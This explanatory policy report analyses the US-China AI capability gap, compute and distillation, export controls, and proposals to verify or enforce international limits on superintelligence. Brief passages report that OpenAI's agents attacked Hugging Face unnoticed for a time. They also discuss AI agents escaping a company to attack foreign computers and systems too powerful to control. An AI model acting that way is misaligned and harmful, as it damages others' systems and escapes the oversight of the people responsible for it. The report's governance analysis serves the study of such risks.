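Epoch AI compared when American and Chinese models reached the same levels on its capability index. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Those data end in December 2025, but more recent estimates are similar. In July 2026 Moonshot presented its Kimi K3 as comparable to the best American models, but a joint assessment by the American and British governments put it closer to six months behind in hacking ability, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

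The American lead looks small on the well-known Arena leaderboard, where the gap between the top American and Chinese models shrank from 17% in 2023 to 2.7% in Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, as War on the Rocks reports. Arena ranks models by asking users which of two answers they prefer, and users may see little difference between two good answers to an everyday question. Models with similar Arena scores can still differ widely in their ability to find security flaws or do AI research, which matter more for the danger. On a broader index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 recently scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*.

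A seven-month lag means that Chinese models can now do what American ones could do seven months ago. Chinese companies may need more than seven months to reach today's American level if they are short of chips.

Epoch AI also dates models by their public release. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models private for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly.

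### How much of the lead comes from compute?

ChinaTalk explains the gap using estimates from the Institute for Progress. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. Judging by how capabilities have risen with compute, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that Chinese companies recover about 6.5 months by training on the outputs of American models. That leaves 6.5 months, close to the lag that Epoch AI measured. The match is encouraging, but there is little evidence about the effect of such training, and errors in the two estimates could cancel out.

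Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of the compute advantage is worth about 3.25 months. If R is the ratio of American to Chinese compute, the lead without any copying is roughly

3.25 × log₂(R)

months. The answer depends on whose compute one counts. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%, a ratio of only 5.3. That would imply a lead of just under eight months. The Federal Reserve counted whole countries rather than leading companies, so its ratio is a better guide to what would happen if each government pooled its chips in one national project.

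### Why a slower leader may also slow its followers

ChinaTalk uses "drafting" for all the ways a follower can use a leader's outputs, methods and datasets to progress with fewer resources. In cycling, drafting means riding close behind a leader to save energy.

The best-known way is distillation, which Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, defined for a Senate committee as prompting one model for outputs that can serve as training data for another. American companies now spend more than half of their compute on reinforcement learning and related methods, in which models find solutions by trial and error. With distillation, a follower can copy those solutions and skip most of the trial and error. After DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%, according to Hindustan Times' *China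 increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its models. By September it had accused five Chinese companies of collecting more than 180 million messages in five months. These are accusations by a competitor, and China's Commerce Ministry called similar American claims groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Moonshot attributes Kimi K3's gains to changes in its architecture. But Chinese models measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT.

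Followers can benefit from drafting without breaking any rules. American companies pay high prices for new datasets and practice tasks, which followers can often buy for less a few months later. Followers also know which expensive ideas worked. ChinaTalk therefore thinks that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

Suppose American companies stopped improving their models altogether and Chinese companies did not. For about the first six and a half months, Chinese companies could still copy what American companies had already built. They would then have caught up and have nothing new to copy. If they could build on what they had copied without slowing down, they would take the lead immediately. If they had to rely on their own resources, the institute's estimate implies that they would take the lead about 13 months after the halt began. On these figures, the United States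 could stop for about six to 13 months before losing the lead, and perhaps two months longer if its private models are as far ahead as ChinaTalk thinks.

Anthropic's six-week training delay is far below that range. Gould and Bostock estimate that waiting 60 days before using each new model for research might postpone superintelligence by four months, which is also far below it. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two, but one year is near the top of the range and two years are beyond it, so a slowdown that long would probably need China to slow down too.

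These calculations give every month of lead the same weight. If AI soon makes research several times faster, a month's lead will represent much more capability than it does now, and losing it will matter more. On the other hand, because Chinese companies advance partly by building on American progress, an American slowdown would also delay their development of dangerous models, many of which they would release for anyone to download.

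### Limiting research or delaying releases

ChinaTalk compares government limits on what companies put into research, such as compute or the use of AI to automate it, with rules that make companies hold finished models back longer for testing.

The formula roughly estimates how far limits on compute would set American companies back if Chinese companies adopted no similar limits. The 30% in the table is about the size of the cut in Dean and Larsen's example.

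| American compute for capabilities research, compared with now | Advantage over China | Lead without copying | Lead if copying recovers half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 30% | 4.8 times | 7.4 months | 3.7 months |
| 6% | None | None | None |

The lead would shrink gradually, as companies used up the work they had done before the limit took effect. ChinaTalk concludes that such limits would eliminate a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. The table supports that conclusion if copying always closes half of the gap. If copying instead always closed the full 6.5 months, the 30% limit would leave a lead of less than one month, which is too small to rely on.

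Delaying releases is different because Chinese companies can distil only models they can access. If distillation saves them six months and American companies hold each model back for six months longer, Chinese companies would lose roughly that advantage. The gap between the best American and Chinese models, including unreleased ones, might therefore stay the same or even widen. Customers would see a narrower gap, because the newest American models would not be on sale. ChinaTalk expects American companies to lose some revenue but does not think Chinese companies would necessarily gain it.

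Delaying releases preserves the American lead because companies continue development, but that continued development means delays do little to prevent loss of control inside a company, as in the Hugging Face attack. Limits on research address that danger directly but reduce the lead. A government could combine the two, using longer delays to recover some of the lead lost to the limits.

### What could make the estimates wrong?

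China could erase the American lead by stealing the weights of an unreleased model. It would gain the model's abilities at once, although Chinese companies would still have fewer chips to run it on. If American companies spend time on security during a slowdown, they may therefore protect more of their lead than they lose by slowing down.

Smuggling makes it hard to estimate how much compute China has. Epoch AI reports that American prosecutors have accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a company that was sending them on to China. Trade data are also consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion worth through Malaysia, according to its *Geopolitics of AI*. If Chinese companies had twice as much compute as Epoch AI thinks, their lag behind American companies without copying would be about three months shorter.

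A Chinese company could also find a much better method. DeepSeek has already trained powerful models with far less compute than its American rivals use. But scarcity does not make companies more inventive on average, because companies with more chips can try more ideas. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). American companies can also adopt Chinese discoveries. A longer race may help China more than a better method would. The AI Futures Project expects the United States to win a race that ends this decade, but thinks China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances came in the 2030s.

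New defences against distillation are the hardest factor to judge. American companies now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect anyone collecting outputs in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that the amount of data distillers collect has fallen by 90 to 99%, but it expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. When a model writes software, customers still see its code and most of its actions, so a follower can learn from those without the hidden reasoning.

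If the defences do work, the lead could grow towards 13 months, which would give American companies more time to spend on safety. But Chinese progress would then depend much less on American progress, so slowing down American companies would no longer slow Chinese ones much. An argument for a slowdown therefore shouldn't count on both a 13-month lead and Chinese companies slowing down along with American ones.

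### Export controls

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei, in his September essay, asked Washington to keep these chips and machines out of China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres.

The US Commerce Department has since restricted remote access to advanced compute. Under a rule that took effect on November 19, certain foreign data centres need a licence to provide large amounts of it to companies headquartered in China. Some operators that already do so have until February 17, 2027, to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

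The rule could hurt some companies badly. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources as saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. It also cites unnamed sources as saying that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 is already behind schedule, partly because of defences against distillation. China as a whole is less exposed. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. By the formula above, losing both would add a little under three months to the American lead. Chinese companies may replace some of the lost compute by renting through middlemen in countries such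 as Japan or Kazakhstan.

Chinese-made chips are unlikely to fill the gap soon. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and that this figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 without foreign memory chips.

American policy on chip sales to China may affect the lead as much as a slowdown would. The Institute for Progress (IFP) estimated that with no exports or smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China. Unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 chip would cut this to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. Even a fall from 21 to 6.7 times would be about as large as the one the table shows for the 30% limit. The American government has approved the H200 for sale to China, but China has in effect blocked imports to help its own chipmakers.

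Supporters of export controls say a larger lead would let the United States slow down comfortably. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, asked people in Washington how large the lead would have to be, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks the fear of losing is no longer based on the evidence. For example, China's plentiful electricity, which people cite as an advantage, cannot make up for missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. If no lead ever feels large enough, export controls will not cause a slowdown, even if they widen the lead.

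### What China has said and done

Chinese officials say they want AI to be safe, but they reject the American proposals for making it safe. When reporters asked about Amodei's essay on September 14, Guo Jiakun of the Foreign Ministry said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. The phrase "Cold War playbook", which Alberto attributed to China's leadership, comes from an editorial in the state-run Global Times. The head of the Ministry of State Security has separately called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks.

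Chinese critics object partly to the motives behind American calls for a slowdown. Amodei asked for Chinese cooperation and tighter controls on Chinese companies in the same essay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on frontier safety would look like while the United States restricts China's access to frontier compute. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai cites reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information about Chinese distillation of their models through the Frontier Model Forum, which they helped found to advance safety research. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told the Global Times that no company would really slow down and that all of them "want others to slow down". American officials suspect that China, too, wants others to slow down while it continues.

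China has slowed its own companies before. In 2023 they had to wait three to six months to release new models while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment says in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Companies still have to submit test results to regulators, but most of this work concerns political and social content rather than catastrophic risks. The government could therefore delay dangerous models if its leaders decided the models threatened the state. Sheehan thinks AI-enabled cyberattacks could persuade them.

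It is less clear that China is racing for superintelligence. Chan told a congressional committee in April that national programmes such as "AI Plus" aim to put AI into manufacturing, healthcare and government. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race for superintelligence, and warn that an American sprint could provoke it to do so. China's companies are more openly competitive. When Musk predicted in June that a Chinese company would match Claude Fable in early 2027, Tang Jie of Zhipu replied that it "won't take that long".

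Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House on September 24. That morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too, according to WVIA's *Trump and Xi strike cordial tone at summit amid underlying tensions* (2026). Xi instead said that both countries had the ability and responsibility to keep AI under human control, which is compatible with a slowdown but does not commit China to one.

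The next day the White House announced a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. They also set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* reports that Chinese state media confirmed the hotline. The hotline could help if AI agents escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise mistake the attack for a deliberate act by the other government. But a government can use it only for incidents it knows about, and OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. Neither the hotline nor the dialogue limits how fast either country may develop AI.

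## Could an international limit on AI be checked and enforced?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to know whether the other was complying, because neither would have much reason to hold back unless it expected the other to do so too. A government that cannot monitor its rival's data centres may expect its rival to cheat and so cheat first, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons.

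Verification (checking that a party is doing what it promised) must also be quick. Inspectors need to find a secret project while other governments can still stop it, because discovering the breach after the cheater had built superintelligence would do little good.

### Why inspectors would start with chips

AI chips are easier to monitor than software or training methods because they are physical, expensive and very hard to make. Anyone can copy software in seconds, and a new training method may exist only in a researcher's head. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that one company, ASML, builds all the machines that print the finest circuits, and another, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors. Only three companies make the fast memory these chips need. Inspectors could therefore follow each new chip from the factory to a data centre, and governments could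 halt production at any factory that inspectors could not enter.

Frontier training also needs thousands of chips working together. Researchers often measure computing capacity in units of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. Ten thousand H100s draw about 10 megawatts around the clock and need cooling equipment large enough for satellites to see.

Kapoor and Narayanan say that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium. Chips come closest, but they have far more legitimate uses than enriched uranium does, so inspectors would need to know both where each large group of chips was and what it was being used for.

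### A treaty to halt progress

The strictest detailed proposal is the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares's organisation. The United States and China would lead a coalition that stopped AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades. People could still use existing models.

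| Activity | Limit | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 calculations | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 calculations | Allowed with approval, monitoring and approved methods |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 calculations | Prohibited |
| Keeping chips together | More than the equivalent of 16 H100s | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

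The ban on new models starts at a hundredth of the compute threshold in the American state laws. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10^24 calculations for its R1 model, so nobody could legally train another model on that scale. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten review would start the ban at 10^27 calculations.

The rule about 16 chips supports the limits on training. Each H100 can perform at most about 9.89 × 10^14 calculations a second, so 16 of them would need

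10^24 / (16 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

to reach the ban, which is two years. Real training runs at perhaps 40% of that speed, so it would take about five years. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few private individuals own that many.

Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, power use and informers. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers developed tamper-resistant monitoring devices. The coalition would also outlaw research into more capable general AI and research that could defeat the monitoring. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

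Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. If a government or company broke the rules, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project by other means. Restrictions would end only when conditions were much safer, for instance after alignment researchers had succeeded for years and broadly agreed on methods for superintelligence.

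Under the draft, surprise inspections need approval from an Executive Council that at first consists of the United States and China and acts only by consensus. Either government could apparently block an inspection of its own sites. The other would then have to rely on its spies or treat the refusal as evidence of cheating.

### A slower, more open build-up

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published a less restrictive proposal, *AI 2040*, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. *AI 2040* calls its scenario "Plan A" because the scenario is a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

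*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the project, and interviews with its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, describe the main stages:

- In 2027 and 2028 Congress passes modest transparency rules, and AI comes to dominate the presidential election.
- Around 2029 the United States and China make a deal. They locate existing chips, take joint control of the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both countries can inspect.
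- In the early 2030s companies train better models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both governments raise at the same time.
- In the mid-2030s they pause at AI about as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment.
- Around 2040, if they are very sure that these systems are aligned, governments give them the final say over such things as nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

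Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, write that the pause can continue if alignment remains unsolved. Plan A is slower than a race, but in the scenario the economy still roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that companies would publish everything they did in the data centres used for research and training. Other data centres would serve customers, whose conversations would stay as private as they are now. Slow connections between chips would make these customer data centres very inefficient for training.

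Plan A also includes a precaution in case the deal collapses. By then companies would have many more chips than when the deal began, so a renewed race would go much faster. The new data centres would therefore have kill switches that either country could use. As a cruder alternative, Kokotajlo suggests building America's new data centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada. If the two countries fell out, each could quickly seize the other's data centres, though the owners would probably destroy their chips first.

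Scher and colleagues' proposal would prohibit research that makes general AI more capable, whereas Plan A would let it continue and publish it. Publication would help outsiders find dangerous practices, but it would also give secret projects the latest methods. Plan A would therefore heavily restrict new methods and improve models mainly by adding chips, because a secret project can copy methods but not chips. Plan A acknowledges that it is unclear how well this would work, and suggests also studying a version that publishes less.

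### How small could a hidden data centre be?

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found that most of the proposed measures concern facilities inspectors already know about. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. The table uses their descriptions, and its times assume chips run at 40% of maximum speed.

| H100s in the facility | What an outsider might notice | Time to perform 10^24 calculations | Time to perform 10^26 calculations |
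|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | A site that is difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | Cooling towers too large for the building | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hotel or hospital | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10 months | 80 years |

In a small test, a program that looks for data centres in satellite images found every one above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think satellites and other methods can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100 chips if nobody is hiding them. Even a site with 100,000 might escape detection if a government is hiding it.

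By these figures, a secret facility with 1,000 H100s could break the 10^24 limit in Scher and colleagues' draft within a month. A limit of 10^26 would be easier to check, because breaking it within a year takes more than 8,000 H100s. But the lower limit has a larger safety margin. If only models far above 10^24 are dangerous, the coalition could miss some small breaches and still stop a large one in time. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows where the danger starts.

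The world already has enough untraced AI chips for a large secret project. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the rest. Intelligence agencies might do better than this search, which relied on public information.

Plan A is more optimistic and expects governments to find 98.5% of existing chips. It accepts that a country could hide the rest but argues that it would progress too slowly to matter. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself very rapidly.

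That conclusion depends on how much a shortage of chips slows research. AI Futures Project's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* gives a best guess that a tenfold cut in compute makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with a likely range of 3.5 to 8. Kokotajlo told Lawfare it might be about three times slower. If each tenfold cut has the same effect, a secret project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower by the first figure and nine times slower by the second. If an open project would take six months to get from fully automated research to superintelligence, the secret one would take 18 years or four and a half. Only the longer delay would give Plan A enough time.

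### Cheaper training and unseen research

Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, while Ho and colleagues' more recent estimate is sixfold. A capability that takes 100,000 chips today would need only 1,000 after about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one, and a facility with 1,000 chips is much easier to hide. A single discovery can also reduce compute needs as much as several ordinary improvements combined. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced them about sevenfold.

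Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research as well as training. They fear that without such restrictions, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and governments would have to monitor those too. They regard such monitoring as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Research is harder to monitor because it leaves fewer physical traces. Inspectors can check that companies do not use forbidden methods on monitored chips, which would include those in nearly all the largest data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) concedes that these checks cannot stop people in a secret data centre from inventing a method and using it there.

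Scher and colleagues rely partly on the small number of people who can do frontier research, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Governments could interview them, protect whistleblowers and look for experts who suddenly change jobs. This might expose a large programme, though a few loyal scientists could keep quiet.

AI is making this method less reliable. Claude has already carried out alignment research projects, and a government could use similar systems to develop forbidden methods. Interviewing people would not reveal what those systems had done. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once AI can automate much of its own development, governments will have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Their draft mainly controls training, so it might already need stricter monitoring than they proposed in 2025.

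But researchers usually need many chips to test new methods. If they can make little progress without large experiments, controlling chips would slow research too. The AI Futures Project lists the size of this effect among its open questions.

### Which tools exist now?

Governments could start with the tools near the top of this table, but they would rely mostly on those further down to check what chips are doing without exposing commercial or military secrets.

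| Tool | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | In use |
| Sales and customer records | Who bought most chips | In use |
| Visits by inspectors | Which chips are at a known site | In use |
| Timed signals to a chip | Roughly where the chip is | Possible with existing technology, but new to export checks |
| Equipment that limits a data centre to serving customers | That nobody can train a large model there | Partly developed |
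| Devices that record network traffic | Whether the chips are doing the declared work | Feasibility studies and designs |
| AI auditors that keep secrets, and reliable lie detectors | Whether somebody is hiding a project | Research goals |

Companies' statements can already be checked against satellite images. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a site in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's site in Memphis with announcements about them, and found discrepancies.

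According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), governments could use on-site inspections now, but these need a lot of staff and cannot provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, designed to catch someone actively deceiving the inspectors, are not yet feasible.

Timed signals could help inspectors find a chip that its owner had moved. Servers at known locations send the chip a message and measure how long the reply takes. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can be no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such methods on American export controls first. That would improve enforcement now and show which methods were reliable enough for an international agreement.

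Network taps are devices that copy the data passing through a cable. Training normally sends much more data between chips than a data centre exchanges with its customers, so the traffic can help reveal what the chips are doing. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that monitoring a data centre's external connections would cost less than 0.01% of the price of the data centre. Monitoring the internal connections is harder because they carry far more data.

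Each government would also worry that the other had tampered with the device or would use it to steal secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that both could trust to record the traffic for later checks, but offers only a schematic design. Some chips could also report on themselves. Scher and colleagues call this technology immature and say that an owner whose location was unknown could refuse to install the necessary software.

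Money does not seem to be the main obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates that the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add between 0.1% and 1% to the price of each new data centre. *Introducing Plan A* gives an estimate of one or two years to develop the equipment. Although that is short by the standards of treaties, AI can change a lot in that time, so governments that want the option of an agreement should pay for the work before they start negotiating.

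### Could threats of sabotage replace a treaty?

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief, proposed relying on deterrence. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that if one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and eventually bombing data centres. Each country would know this and hold back. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

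Deterrence has the advantage of not requiring a treaty. But a government can sabotage only a project it knows about, so hidden data centres are as much a problem as they would be under a treaty. It must also decide when a rival has gone too far. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so two governments could judge the same project very differently. A government might attack a project that was no threat, or wait until a dangerous one was finished.

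Kokotajlo expects that if an agreement broke down, frightened governments might fire missiles at each other's data centres, which he fears could lead to a third world war. Plan A's kill switches are meant to let a country destroy the chips without attacking anybody's territory. They would work only if both countries had agreed to install them.

The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also relies on force if sanctions fail. Its advantage over deterrence alone is that governments would agree in advance what counts as a violation, and a suspected country could admit inspectors to show it had complied. Sabotage might still help enforce such a treaty against a country that refused inspection.

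### Do the reasons for racing also favour cooperation?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman make a more basic argument against racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, a paper from January 2025. People who want the United States to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same assumption makes a race extremely dangerous:

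1. A rival that expects to lose has a strong reason to attack before the leader finishes.
2. A system powerful enough to defeat a major country might also be too powerful for its developer to control.
3. Whoever controlled such a system could use it to overthrow democracy at home.

A government that accepts all this should prefer joint restraint to winning a race, and would race only if it could not trust its rival to hold back. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. It has the same structure as a stag hunt, and reliable verification could resolve it.

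The argument is a persuasive reply to someone who says the United States must race because superintelligence would be so powerful. It is weaker against a government that expects to keep control and to win before its rival can attack. Such a government may prefer racing even with perfect verification. A government that doubts superintelligence is coming would have little interest in a treaty about it, though it might build dangerous systems to gain smaller advantages.

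### Who would restrain the inspectors?

An agreement strong enough to detect cheating could also help governments control their own people. Scher and colleagues admit that their proposal includes tools an authoritarian government could abuse, such as centralised data centres and systems for tracking researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could leave one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever built. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, oversight by several countries and public reporting.

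The reply is strong for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but someone who thinks it is distant or harmless would see the new powers as dangerous and of little benefit. Some measures are also riskier than others. Counting chips in a large data centre intrudes on a few companies, but questioning scientists about their work could easily become political surveillance.

Plan A tries to reduce this danger by publishing what happens in the research data centres. Outsiders could then notice if officials punished one company and ignored the same conduct in another. Each country would regulate its own companies, so no world regulator would hold all the power. But publication cannot force a government to obey its own rules, and the United States and China would still have far more influence over the agreement than anyone else.

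### Would either government agree?

Neither government has offered to accept foreign inspectors in its AI data centres. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5% to 20%. Kokotajlo raised his estimate from 15% to 18% after the Hugging Face attack. He thinks there would still be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe if governments adopted the plan.

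Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that good verification would not settle who gains from a deal. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American methods and time to catch up. This could attract China, but American leaders might reject the deal for the same reason. China would see an agreement that kept a large American lead as containment. Plan A's supporters can answer that China is behind and would welcome an enforced tie, but that doesn't explain why the United States would sign.

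Another critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, complains that Plan A explains how governments would monitor everyone's chips but not how they would make decisions. Inspectors might agree that a company had trained a model while their governments disagreed about whether it was too dangerous. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, this disagreement would leave the existing limits in place, because new decisions need consensus. Plan A raises its ceiling repeatedly, so it depends much more on having a procedure for settling disputes.

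Agreements between rivals can also end for reasons unrelated to verification. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after Russia suspended its participation during the war in Ukraine. Plan A would have to last about ten years, and the other proposal perhaps several decades.

Both proposals could begin with smaller steps. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments first exchange information and build confidence. Kokotajlo now partly regrets that his scenario postpones serious American regulation until after a deal with China. He thinks Congress is more likely to act first, and that China would be more willing to join a system already working in the United States. American inspectors could then test their equipment on American companies, where a mistake would be much less likely to cause an international crisis.
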